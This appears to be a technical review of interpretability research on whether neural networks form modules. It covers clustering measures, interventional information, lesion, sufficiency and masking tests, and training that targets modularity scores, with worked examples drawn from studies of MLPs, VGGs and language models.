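Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, asked whether neurons that respond to similar inputs also have similar effects on the output. They trained 270 MLPs on MNIST, nine for each of 30 settings of L1 regularisation, L2 regularisation and dropout. Each MLP had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They discarded 21 with an accuracy below 80 per cent and compared the remaining 249 with 500 untrained networks.

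They defined four measures of similarity. Two are "upstream", meaning they depend on how inputs affect the neurons, and two are "downstream", meaning they depend on how the neurons affect the output.

| Measure | Type | Two neurons are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | their activations vary together over the dataset |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | small changes to the same pixels affect both |
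| Output sensitivity | Downstream | small changes to either affect the same class scores |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | the effect of one on the loss depends on the activation of the other |

Each measure also has a normalised version, which divides by the neurons' own values, the way correlation normalises covariance, making eight measures in total. Normalisation matters because multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 multiplies its covariances by 10 and divides its output sensitivities by 10, but doesn't change the normalised versions. For every measure, Lange and colleagues averaged over the inputs before taking the absolute value, so a link that is positive on half the inputs and equally negative on the other half counts as zero.

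Lange and colleagues then searched for the partition of each layer that gave the highest Q. Dropout raised Q more than the other kinds of regularisation did, especially for the upstream measures, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed. They concluded that dropout turns neurons into near-copies of one another, perhaps so that a copy can stand in for a neuron that is switched off.

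Redundancy is a reason to doubt that a high Q means a division of labour. If a layer has six unrelated neurons and we replace each with ten copies, Q rises from zero to 0.83, but the layer computes nothing new. Lange and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also explain why dropout made the weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments.

Lange and colleagues compared how the upstream and downstream measures grouped each layer's neurons, scoring the similarity of the partitions from 0 to 1. Agreement was usually good within each type of measure but low between the two types. The downstream measures already agreed with one another in untrained networks, while agreement among the upstream ones appeared only with training. Training also slightly increased agreement between the two types, and strong L1 regularisation made some upstream and downstream partitions moderately similar.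 In the published version, Lange and colleagues report the same main results for a collection of feedforward networks trained on classification tasks.

Neurons with similar activations can have different effects on the network's output. In a digit classifier, two neurons might both detect a loop at the top of a digit, while one raises the score for 8 and the other for 9. The reverse can also happen, as when two neurons detect different strokes but both raise the score for 7. Researchers therefore have to define a neuron's function before they cluster, because the clusters depend heavily on that definition.

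The experiment also supports the worry about datasets. The search typically found two to six clusters per layer, and training had little effect on the number. Lange and colleagues think this reflects MNIST more than anything the networks learned. They also doubt that the usual null model of Q gives the right expected similarity between neurons. Correcting the null model could change the values of Q and possibly the partitions, so it would be useful to know whether the two types would still disagree.

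### Measuring information under intervention

A proposal from 2022 aims to measure what neurons send to each other instead of how similar they are. Its starting point is mutual information, the number of bits that the activation of one neuron reveals about the activation of another. For neurons $B$ and $C$,

$$I(B;C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P(c \mid b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid b)}{P(c)}.$$

To estimate mutual information, one would sort each neuron's activations into about ten ranges and count how often each combination occurs. Unlike correlation, mutual information can detect relations of any shape, including when one neuron's activation is the square of another's. But it doesn't solve the problem of the ducks and shadows, since the duck neurons still carry some information about the number of shadows.

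Subtracting the information that both neurons get from the input doesn't isolate what one neuron passes to the other. The input completely determines every activation in an ordinary network, so nothing remains after the subtraction. Suppose the input is 345,789, neuron $B$ divides it by three, and neuron $C$ adds the result to the original number. $C$ uses $B$'s result, but the input alone determines both values, so this calculation finds that no information passes from $B$ to $C$.

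The proposal is therefore to intervene. Researchers would run the network on the dataset while setting $B$ to values that don't match the current input. They would draw these values from the usual distribution of $B$ and record how $C$ responds. The measure becomes

$$\sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(b))\,\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(b))}{P(c)},$$

where $\mathrm{do}(b)$ means that someone has forced the activation to be $b$. Changing a duck neuron has no effect on the shadow neurons, so the measure gives zero for that pair, as it should.

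Coin tosses show an advantage of the interventional measure and a problem with it. Suppose the input is a fair coin and $B$ copies it. If $C$ copies $B$, the ordinary and interventional measures both give 1 bit. If $C$ copies the coin directly, the ordinary measure still gives 1 bit, but the interventional one correctly gives 0. Now suppose $C$ is 1 whenever $B$ differs from the coin. Without intervention this never happens, so $P(c = 1)$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite result. If we instead compute $P(c)$ from the intervened runs, the result is 0 bits, because $C$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever we do to $B$. But for any given coin toss, $B$ completely determines $C$. Measuring the information separately for each input and averaging would give the right answer, 1 bit.

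To turn this into a modularity score, one would look for the division of the network into two parts that exchange the least information, and compare that amount with the average over all divisions. Measuring single neurons is feasible, since 1,000 neurons with ten values each take 10,000 runs over the dataset. But even 64 neurons have about $9 \times 10^{18}$ divisions into two parts, which is too many to check. The proposal suggests sampling divisions to estimate the average, and finding the best one with a genetic algorithm or a substitute measure that takes less computation. Groups of neurons are also hard to measure, because 20 neurons with ten values each have $10^{20}$ possible combinations, too many to estimate their probabilities from any dataset.

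The measure was proposed as an intuition, without a proof. The researchers had checked it only on a simple thought experiment with coin tosses and planned to test it on very small networks. They were unsure which values to force on $B$ and how to treat parts that span several layers and send information in both directions. A forced value can also put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and its response there may be poor evidence of how it normally operates.

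### Co-active neurons in language models

Recent work has applied activation graphs to language models, with different precautions against noise. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how transformers process rare tokens, builds its graph from Pearson correlations over 1,000 contexts. It keeps edges with a correlation above 0.1 or below −0.1, runs Louvain 100 times, and selects the partition with the highest Q. It then checks the result using spectral clustering with two to eight clusters, and concludes that there is no clustering.

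With 1,000 independent contexts, the correlation of two unrelated neurons has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so roughly one pair in 600 would pass the 0.1 threshold by chance. Among 1,000 neurons, that is about 800 edges, an average of 1.6 for each neuron. A random graph this sparse has a Q above 0.7 if the signs of its edges are ignored, so a high Q here would mean little without a baseline. A negative result might come from the threshold, which would remove any group whose neurons have correlations below it, but noise can't easily explain one. The spectral check is also doubtful because the edges are signed, and only variants of the method that compute degrees from absolute weights can handle signed edges.

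In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale, with Llama-3.1-8B and ten million prompts. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation at the end of the prompt by its gradient, which is how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the log probability of the predicted token. The score therefore depends on both the neuron's inputs and its effect on the output. For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, then counted how often each pair appeared together.

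Neurons that appear in many prompts often appear together even if they are unrelated, so the edge weight is a z-score that compares the number of joint appearances with the number expected from how often each neuron appears. Shilov and colleagues kept edges with a z-score of at least 8 and a count of at least 5. Both thresholds are necessary. If two neurons each appear in 300 of the ten million prompts, they should appear together 0.009 times on average, so a single joint appearance would have a z-score of about 10 and pass the first threshold.

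This null model corrects for how often each neuron appears, but not for topic. A quarter of the main prompts came from mathematical texts. Suppose two neurons each appear in 1 per cent of all prompts, always mathematical ones, and are otherwise unrelated. They would appear together in 4,000 prompts, compared with 1,000 under the null model, for a z-score of about 95. Some clusters may therefore reflect the mix of texts, just as the duck and shadow neurons reflected the photographs. Shilov and colleagues report that the method is sensitive to the data used to build the graph.

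They clustered the graph with Leiden at six resolutions and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They then tested each group on new prompts instead of relying on the clustering score. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and if keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers left the prediction largely intact. For 10.3 per cent of prompts, some group passed in at least one layer. Shuffling neurons between groups within each layer reduced this to about 3 per cent, so most of the successes depend on which neurons the method grouped.

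A smaller comparison with one million prompts shows how much the downstream part matters:

| How the method selects neurons | Prompts with a group that passes |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone (three versions) | 2.53–2.74% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Groups based on activations alone did no better than shuffled ones. The shuffled groups are a demanding baseline because they reuse neurons from groups that had already passed the tests, so activations may still contain useful information. But the result fits what Lange and colleagues found, that neurons can respond similarly without having similar effects.

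Some of the groups that passed also resemble the near-copies that Lange and colleagues found with dropout. One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six hardly changes the prediction, and keeping just two preserves almost all of the group's effect. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron disrupts the prediction.

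## Testing whether clusters do separate jobs

To find out whether a cluster is a module, researchers have to run the network and interfere with it. If the duck neurons form a module in the network that counts ducks and shadows, removing them should ruin the duck count and leave the shadow count intact (the removal test). They should still be able to count ducks when the shadow neurons are switched off (sufficiency), and they should all respond to parts of ducks (coherence). A cluster that passes all three tests is very probably a module, but each test can mislead when used alone.

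### How each test can mislead

Removing clusters one at a time can miss an important cluster if another does the same job. Suppose a digit classifier has two identical groups of neurons that detect loops, and the next layer needs a signal from only one of them. Removing either group alone doesn't reduce accuracy, so both seem useless, but removing both makes the network fail on 6, 8 and 9.

Removing a neuron can also make it look more important than it is, by putting the network in a state that never occurred in training. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 4 on every input, and neuron B receives it with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −4 that cancels it. A gives B no information about the input, but setting A to zero lowers B's total by 4, which may stop B from activating on any input. Setting A to its average activation would avoid the damage here, but an average can also be a value that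 the next layer never received in training. For example, a neuron whose activation is always either 0 or 10 may have an average of 5.

The damage from removing a group is also a poor guide to how much of a job the group does. Shilov and colleagues measured damage to a language model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. Removing the six neurons that make the model predict a word starting with a vowel after "an" gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same six layers, including those six, gave only 3.15. This may be because some of the other neurons raise the probability of words that start with a consonant, an effect the six normally outweigh.

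If a lesion harms one task and spares another, the harmed task may just be harder, and so more sensitive to any damage. A double dissociation, in which a second lesion has the opposite effect, rules this out. However, Béna and Goodman warn, citing earlier work in neuroscience, that even double dissociations can mislead if researchers make only one lesion at a time.

A sufficiency test is too easy to pass if the network hardly needs the neurons that researchers switch off, and it can also be too easy if they retrain part of the network for the test. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an earlier version of their study, Béna and Goodman found that a recurrent network with random recurrent weights could still recognize digits extremely well after they retrained only its output weights. The activations still contained much of the original image, and the new output weights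 learned to identify the digit from them. Béna and Goodman therefore added a bottleneck of five neurons before the output, too few to hold much of the image but enough to hold the identity of the digit.

Coherence can mislead because a neuron may respond mainly to one task and still be necessary for another. In the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues, about 30 per cent of neurons varied mostly with one of the two tasks. Yet removing neurons on this basis produced no dissociation, because the damage to the other task outweighed any selective effect. Searching directly for the best assignment of neurons to tasks raised the dissociation score from zero to only 0.08.

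### Comparing clusters with random groups

Hod and colleagues ran the main test of clusters from neural network graphs. They clustered MLPs and small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, VGGs trained on CIFAR-10, and larger networks trained on ImageNet. They built some graphs from weights and others from correlations between activations, and each graph covered either the whole network or one layer and its neighbours. They used 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for the ImageNet ones.

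They then split each cluster by layer, because neurons at different depths tend to represent different things, and tested each subcluster separately. They skipped any subcluster that contained a single neuron or an entire layer, so clusters made of whole layers don't affect the results. However, they never removed all of a multi-layer cluster at once. If its subclusters can compensate for one another, each would look unimportant when tested alone.

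For every subcluster, they drew 19 random groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer, and took four measurements on each group:

- The loss of accuracy after they set all the weights into and out of the group to zero.
- The range of that loss over the classes. A loss of 30 points on sevens and 2 points on zeros gives a range of 28, while an equal loss on every digit gives 0.
- The visualisation score. They optimised an image to excite the whole group as strongly as possible, and recorded the sum of the absolute activations.
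- The entropy of the network's output for that image, which is low if the image makes the network confident of one class.

The loss of accuracy measures importance, and the other three measure coherence. To combine the subclusters of a network, Hod and colleagues ranked each one against its 19 random groups. Rank $r$ out of 20 becomes the percentile $p = (r - 0.5)/20$, so the strongest result gets 0.025. The Fisher statistic is the average of the negative logarithms,

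$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

A first place contributes 3.69 and a last place 0.03. If the clusters were no different from random groups, every rank would be equally likely and the expected value would be 0.98. A higher value means unusually many subclusters ranked near the top.

The effect measure describes the typical subcluster. It is the average of

$$\frac{2x}{x + \mu},$$

where $x$ is the measurement for a subcluster and $\mu$ the average for its random groups. It is 0 when $x$ is zero, 1 when $x$ equals $\mu$, and close to 2 when $x$ is very large.

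The two statistics can disagree. For the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10, with clusters from the weights of the whole network, the Fisher statistic for accuracy loss was 1.50 but the effect measure was 0.68. In an invented example that gives almost the same pair, removing any random group lowers accuracy by about 1 point, while removing a subcluster either lowers it by 5 points or has no effect.

| Loss of accuracy | Share of subclusters | Rank | Contribution to the Fisher statistic | Contribution to the effect measure |
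|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 40% | First | 3.69 | 1.67 |
| None | 60% | Last | 0.03 | 0 |
| Average | | | 1.49 | 0.67 |

Some clusters therefore matter a great deal, while the typical one matters less than a random group. Hod and colleagues count this as a positive result because the method has found some important groups. The example also shows a limitation of the effect measure, which caps each subcluster's contribution at 2. The average loss is 2 points, twice that of the random groups, but the cap keeps the effect measure below 1.

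For the same reason, the effect measure can fall below 1 by chance. If half of all random groups caused a 2-point drop and the other half caused none, a new group drawn at random would have an expected effect of about 0.67. This may have happened with the MLPs' activation clusters, whose effect measure was 0.65 even though their Fisher statistic for the range over classes was 1.00, the level of chance. Computing the effect measure for some of the random groups, as if they were clusters, would give a fairer baseline than 1.

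### What the clusters responded to

These are some of the results for clustering the whole network at once. Each cell gives the Fisher statistic, then the effect measure.

| Network and graph | Accuracy loss | Range over classes | Visualisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST, weights | 2.13 / 1.12 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 1.32 / 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, weights | 1.50 / 0.68 | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.46 / 0.87 |
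| VGG, CIFAR-10, activations | 1.40 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.68 | 2.34 / 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet, weights | 2.54 / 1.21 | 0.49 / 0.79 | 1.72 / 1.04 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet, activations | 1.89 / 1.13 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 1.82 / 1.07 |

For accuracy loss, the Fisher statistic was significantly above chance in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method. The effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five of them, four of which involved VGG-16. In his thesis, Filan concludes that some but not all of the groups that clustering finds are important and coherent.

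Clusters were almost never specific to a class. The range over classes was significantly above chance only for the weight clusters of the CIFAR-10 VGGs, at 2.12 for the whole network and 1.27 for single layers. In VGG-16 it was far below chance, so removing a cluster damaged the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did. The entropy of the output rarely differed from chance. A network may still divide its work by features that many classes share, such as edges, textures or shapes.

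The visualisation score fits that possibility better. It was significantly above chance in 15 of 20 combinations, though in none of those for the small convolutional networks. The highest values came from activation clusters in the CIFAR-10 VGGs. This is expected, because an image that excites one neuron should also excite others whose activations are correlated with it. The weight clusters of the ImageNet VGGs are better evidence, since the clustering used no activations. Overall, neither kind of graph clearly did better, even though weight graphs contain no information about how the network behaves on data.

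But clusters can score highly without doing separate sub-tasks. Clustering might put neurons with large weights in one cluster and neurons with small weights in others. Removing the large-weight cluster would then reduce accuracy a lot, while removing the others would barely affect it, which would give a high Fisher statistic with a low effect measure. The visualisation score has a similar problem because it depends on the arbitrary scale of each neuron, so a cluster with large incoming weights can score well even if its neurons detect unrelated things. To test this explanation, one could compare each cluster with random groups of neurons whose weights have a similar total size.

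Near-copies of the kind that Lange and colleagues found are another possible explanation, since a cluster of them would be coherent and perhaps important. Hod and colleagues argue against this because activation graphs should pick up more copies than weight graphs, yet activation clusters weren't reliably more important or coherent than weight clusters. The argument fails for the CIFAR-10 VGGs, whose activation clusters had much higher visualisation scores than their weight clusters. Hod and colleagues also trained VGGs without dropout or L2 regularisation, which should have fewer copies, and some clusters in these networks were still unusually important, with Fisher statistics as high as 1.76. It's unclear whether those clusters were also coherent, because the published visualisation results for these networks are identical to the lesion results, probably through a copying mistake.

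In an illustrative experiment, Hod and colleagues used a task whose parts they knew in advance. They trained MLPs on images of two digits side by side, with the last digit of their sum as the label, and clustered the first-layer neurons. They then visualised each cluster by averaging its neurons' correlations with each pixel, flipping signs so that neurons with opposite responses didn't cancel out. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, much more clearly than random groups of neurons did. This suggests clustering can recover a division in the input, but the experiment doesn't show whether each cluster recognises a digit or only receives its pixels.

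### Building the clusters in

Béna and Goodman avoided the uncertainties of clustering by building the groups themselves. In their network of two blocks, with a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them, the structural modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1 - p}{2(1 + p)}.$$

$Q$ is 0.5 when there are no connections between the blocks and 0 when every possible connection exists. Each block receives one digit, and the network must output one of the two digits if both are odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each block needs only one piece of information from the other, which is whether the other's digit is odd or even.

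They measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a new classifier to read each digit from the activations of one block. They trained another classifier on both blocks, then removed one block and measured how much worse the classifier did on each digit. And they checked how similar a block's activations remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed.

All three measures compare how strongly a block is linked to each digit. Suppose the new classifier can read a block's own digit with 95 per cent accuracy and the other block's digit with 85 per cent. Guessing is right 10 per cent of the time, and correcting for this turns the accuracies into scores of 0.94 and 0.83. If both blocks have these scores, the specialisation score is the difference, 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1.

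The blocks still specialised only weakly above an inside share of 0.9, which corresponds to a $Q$ of 0.4. At that share, about 69 of the 625 possible connections are present in each direction between blocks of 25 neurons. The earlier version, with blocks of 100 neurons, gives more exact thresholds. Two measures began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, with fewer than one in 100 of the possible connections between blocks present. The third measure, based on which weights a learned mask keeps, rose from the start, but not substantially until $Q$ reached about 0.4. Béna and Goodman found little or no specialisation at a $Q$ of 0.35.

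This is a problem for the usual interpretation of $Q$, since Newman and Girvan's typical range for networks with clear clusters starts at 0.3. The specialisation is probably weak because $Q$ depends on the number of connections, not on how much information they carry. Identifying which of ten digits an image shows takes only 3.3 bits, which a few connections with real-valued signals can easily carry. A block can therefore receive the identity of the other block's digit while the two still look well separated in the graph.

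The blocks also specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one then helped to predict the other. When both blocks received both images, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both digits. With many connections between the blocks, specialisation fell as soon as they began to communicate, so the result depended on when the researchers measured it.

The measures can also miss a division of labour. In some versions of the network, each block produced its own answer and the network used the more confident one. Often nearly all the final answers came from one block, while the other only supplied information. The block that produced the answers needed information about both digits, so it counted as unspecialised, although the two blocks clearly had different roles.

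The experiment shows that a moderate Q doesn't guarantee specialisation. It is weaker evidence about clusters in ordinary networks, because Béna and Goodman imposed the limit on connections. In an ordinary network, training can strengthen the connections between two groups, and if they stay weak, the groups may have little information to exchange.

### Starting from the sub-task

One can also choose a sub-task first and then look for the weights that perform it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) did this by learning a mask that either keeps each weight or sets it to zero. They argue that weights are better units than neurons because two computations can share a neuron while using different weights.

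The researchers first trained a network on the full task and froze its weights. They then gave each weight an adjustable probability of being kept, starting at 0.9, and trained these probabilities on the sub-task alone. They added a penalty for every weight kept, so only the weights that the sub-task needed should remain. The resulting mask could only keep or delete a weight, because changing its size might have created a new function.

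A good mask can make even a random network perform well, so success with a mask doesn't prove that training created the sub-network. Béna and Goodman checked this and found that their masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. To test whether the weights kept by a mask are necessary, Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask so that it removed exactly those weights. If the weights form a separate module, the inverted mask should ruin the chosen sub-task and leave the other sub-task intact.

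In one experiment, networks learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. An extra input specified the operation, and both operations used the same input and output neurons. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden ones, which suggests some specialisation. With the addition mask, a feedforward network tended to add even when the extra input specified multiplication. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, tended to produce invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

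Overlap alone is hard to interpret because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used every addition weight, the shared weights would have made up only 26 per cent of the weights in the two masks combined. Csordás and colleagues therefore relied mainly on changes in accuracy.

A second experiment tested whether networks reuse weights when they have to do the same operation twice. The network had to compute $a + b$ and $c + d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. Feedforward networks received one pair at a time, so they could have used the same hidden weights for both.

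| Weights that remain | Accuracy on $a + b$ | Accuracy on $c + d$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for $a + b$ | 100% | 1% |
| All except the mask for $a + b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Mask for $c + d$ | 1% | 100% |
| All except the mask for $c + d$ | 92% | 21% |

Guessing gives 1 per cent, so this is a clear double dissociation. The LSTMs separated the two sums even more cleanly. These networks contain two modules by the tests of removal and sufficiency, but both modules do the same job, because the networks learned addition twice.

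Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the computations are. They suspect that networks have trouble learning to route different inputs to one shared module because the weights that move the information also transform it. A clean division between clusters may therefore reflect which inputs go to which outputs, as in the MLPs trained on pairs of digits, and be only weak evidence that the clusters compute different things.

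Networks also failed to reuse weights when a solution already existed. They learned a series of tasks, each with the pixels of MNIST images scrambled in a different way. For each new task, a new first layer could have unscrambled the image and passed it to the existing later layers. The networks mostly used new weights instead, until few unused ones were left.

In another test, the researchers trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and then learned a mask over the weights using data in which "jump" appeared only alone. The other commands in those data still showed every rule for combining words. If the network had used general rules, the mask would have kept the weights needed to combine "jump" with other words. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half the output weights for the jump action, and the masked network performed poorly on the missing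 combinations.

For CIFAR-10, Csordás and colleagues found weights that seemed to serve a single class. They trained a mask on images of nine of the ten classes, leaving the mask of the output layer unchanged. Accuracy fell sharply on the excluded class and only slightly on the others. When they excluded aeroplanes, the network misclassified many of them as birds or ships, whose images also tend to have blue backgrounds.

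Hod and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 but did not find class-specific clusters. The results may differ because the masks selected single weights using knowledge of the classes, while the clustering algorithm grouped whole neurons without that knowledge. Masking may also exaggerate the separation. If the mask is trained on images that include no aeroplanes, deleting the weights that make the network answer "aeroplane" can reduce errors, even if those weights had other uses.

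### Tests in language models

Shilov and colleagues set thresholds for their removal and sufficiency tests on clusters in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a cluster had to change the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. For sufficiency, keeping the cluster but removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to change the prediction by at most 0.2. Removing the cluster together with those other neurons also had to change it by at least 0.7, since otherwise the sufficiency test would be too easy to pass. When removing the other neurons in either test, they kept a few that are important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

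The group that handles "an" passes the test convincingly. Keeping only its six neurons and four of the frequently important ones, out of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers, gave a median KL divergence of 0.053 and changed the probability of the model's top-ranked word by 0.08 on average. Removing the six neurons changed that probability by 0.42, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

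These criteria test only half of a dissociation, because they don't require that removing a group leave other predictions intact. There is indirect evidence that removing the "an" group does leave them intact. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed, 99.7 per cent ended in "an". But this count leaves out any prompt on which the group is necessary but not sufficient, so the group could still have other uses.

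The share of prompts with a group that passes also depends on how many layers the group has to explain. It fell from 10.3 per cent for a single layer to 8.7 per cent for at least four layers and 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. The model has 32 layers, so even the groups that pass the strictest test usually explain only part of a prediction.

Other studies damage parts that the architecture defines. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applies a test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, to models with lesions. Damage to the feed-forward (MLP) layers led to vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, while damage to attention produced different symptoms. This is evidence that the two kinds of component have different roles, though it is weaker than a double dissociation. It also doesn't show whether clusters of neurons within those components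 are specialised.

In a mixture-of-experts language model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Removing an expert has no direct effect on tokens that the router sends elsewhere, so the damage can look selective even if the experts do similar work. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) acknowledges this problem and therefore also examines groups of neurons in ordinary transformers, which have no router.

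Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in language models. In each subspace, they searched for the sentences with the most similar activations. These should be paraphrases in the meaning subspace, and sentences with the same structure but different words in the grammar subspace. This tests whether the two kinds of information are separable in the activations. Testing whether the model also processes them separately would require removing each subspace in turn and measuring which ability suffers.

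## Training a network to score well

Researchers can also train a network to have a better modularity score by changing the loss or the starting weights. This is a hard test for the score. The trained network should contain groups of neurons that do separate jobs if a good score requires them, but training will probably find any easier way to improve the score.

### Penalising eigenvalues

The n-cut is hard to minimise by gradient descent because it depends on a partition, which can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. Filan and colleagues instead penalised the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian. The lower these are, the more easily the graph divides into two, three or four parts.

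The effect of the penalty on a single edge depends on the eigenvector. If $y$ is the eigenvector for eigenvalue $\mu$, scaled so that $\sum_i d_i y_i^2 = 1$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial A_{ij}} = (y_i - y_j)^2 - \mu\,(y_i^2 + y_j^2).$$

Training weakens edges between neurons with very different entries, because the derivative is positive there, and strengthens edges between neurons with similar entries, because the derivative there is negative. For the second eigenvalue of the eight-neuron graph at $e = 0.1$, the derivative is 0.207 for edges between the groups and −0.021 for edges inside them.

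Filan and colleagues rescaled every neuron after each training step so that training couldn't lower the eigenvalues by rescaling alone. Computing eigenvalues was slow, mostly because of a coding problem that they noticed too late, so they used small MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without, then scored each network before and after pruning, using twelve clusters.

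| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

In the pruned networks, the penalty lowered the n-cut by 1.60, but it also lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies by 1.12. About 70 per cent of the improvement came from changes in the weight values themselves, and the rest from how training arranged them. The gap between the networks and their copies still grew from 0.32 to 0.80, so the penalty had some of the intended effect. The share of misclassified digits rose from 6.6 to 10.4 per cent, an increase of more than half, although the paper's abstract reports "little reduction in accuracy".

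Filan and colleagues trained the unpruned networks to be clusterable, and their n-cut fell by 1.09 with no loss of accuracy. But their shuffled copies had even lower n-cuts, so by the relative measure the networks were less clusterable than chance. The MLPs with L1 regularisation showed the same pattern, possibly because in both cases shuffling scatters a few large weights and creates nearly detached groups.

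The trained networks may contain detached groups too. Detaching three pairs of neurons from the rest would bring all three penalised eigenvalues to zero and leave the other neurons as interconnected as before. Since each detached pair lowers the n-cut by about 1, one or two pairs could account for the improvements in the table. A list of cluster sizes would show whether this happened.

### Starting from random groups

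The other method of Filan and colleagues changes only the initial weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of $c$ tags at random, multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by a factor $\beta$ below 1, and multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by

$$1 + (1 - \beta)(c - 1).$$

This keeps the average size of the weights the same. For the MLPs they used ten tags and $\beta = 0.6$, so weights inside a group started at 4.6 times their usual size and weights between groups at 0.6 times. The inside share of a hidden layer therefore began at about 0.46 instead of 0.1. They then trained the networks as usual.

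| Pruned network | n-cut, ordinary start | n-cut, grouped start | n-cut, shuffled copies (grouped start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 8.69 | 6.27 | 9.07 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 10.46 | 10.15 | 10.00 |
| Small convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 10.38 | 10.36 | 10.03 |

Test accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the ordinary networks' accuracy in all four cases. For the MNIST MLPs, the gap between the trained networks and their shuffled copies was 3.45, almost four times the gap that dropout produced.

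This is a problem for treating relative clusterability as a sign of learned modules. The tags were assigned at random before training, so they contain no information about digits or clothes. Pruning probably helped preserve the groups, because it deletes the smallest weights, and the weights between groups started out nearly eight times smaller than those within them. The networks may have learned to use the random groups for different functions, or they may have worked equally well with any arrangement, and training left the initial one largely in place. The n-cut is the same in both cases, but removing the groups one at a time would help distinguish them.

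The method barely worked in convolutional networks. Before pruning, all ten small networks had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy, but only by about 0.1. After pruning, none of them did, and none of the VGGs did at either stage. Filan and colleagues used a milder $\beta$ of 0.8 for these convolutional networks, which starts the inside share at only 0.28, and this may partly explain the poor results.

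### Squared weight as a target

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, trained networks directly on their own score $C$, the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters. With the clusters fixed, $C$ is a smooth function of the weights, unlike n-cut when the clustering is recomputed. Because the weights are squared, large weights between clusters lower the score especially strongly.

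Squaring also inflates the score. In the eight-neuron graph, $C$ is $1/(1+e^2)$, so at $e = 0.1$ it is 0.990, although 9 per cent of the absolute weight runs between the groups. Ordinary networks had scored little above chance, so their scores had a lot of room to rise.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda\, C,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual prediction loss, cross-entropy, and the last term is summed over all the clustered layers. (The paper also gives the formula with a plus sign, which would make training mix the clusters if taken literally.) The text gives $\lambda$ as 40 and the list of settings as 20. Both are very large. A network that guesses among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so at $\lambda = 40$, raising $C$ by 0.06 in one layer lowers the loss as much as learning the whole task perfectly. This may be why the results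 hardly depended on $\lambda$.

Golechha and colleagues fixed the clusters in advance by dividing each layer into equal blocks of consecutive neurons, usually four blocks per layer. They had tried starting from spectral clusters, but the advantage disappeared during training. Arbitrary blocks do no harm in a network trained from scratch, because its hidden neurons are interchangeable at the start. In a pre-trained language model, the neurons already have roles, so the block boundaries can split groups that work together.

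The score itself responded well. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully separated. Two epochs of further training on Wikipedia text raised $C$ for Pythia-70m close to 1:

| $k$ | Chance ($1/k$) | $C$ before | $C$ after | Approximate $f$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 0.88 |
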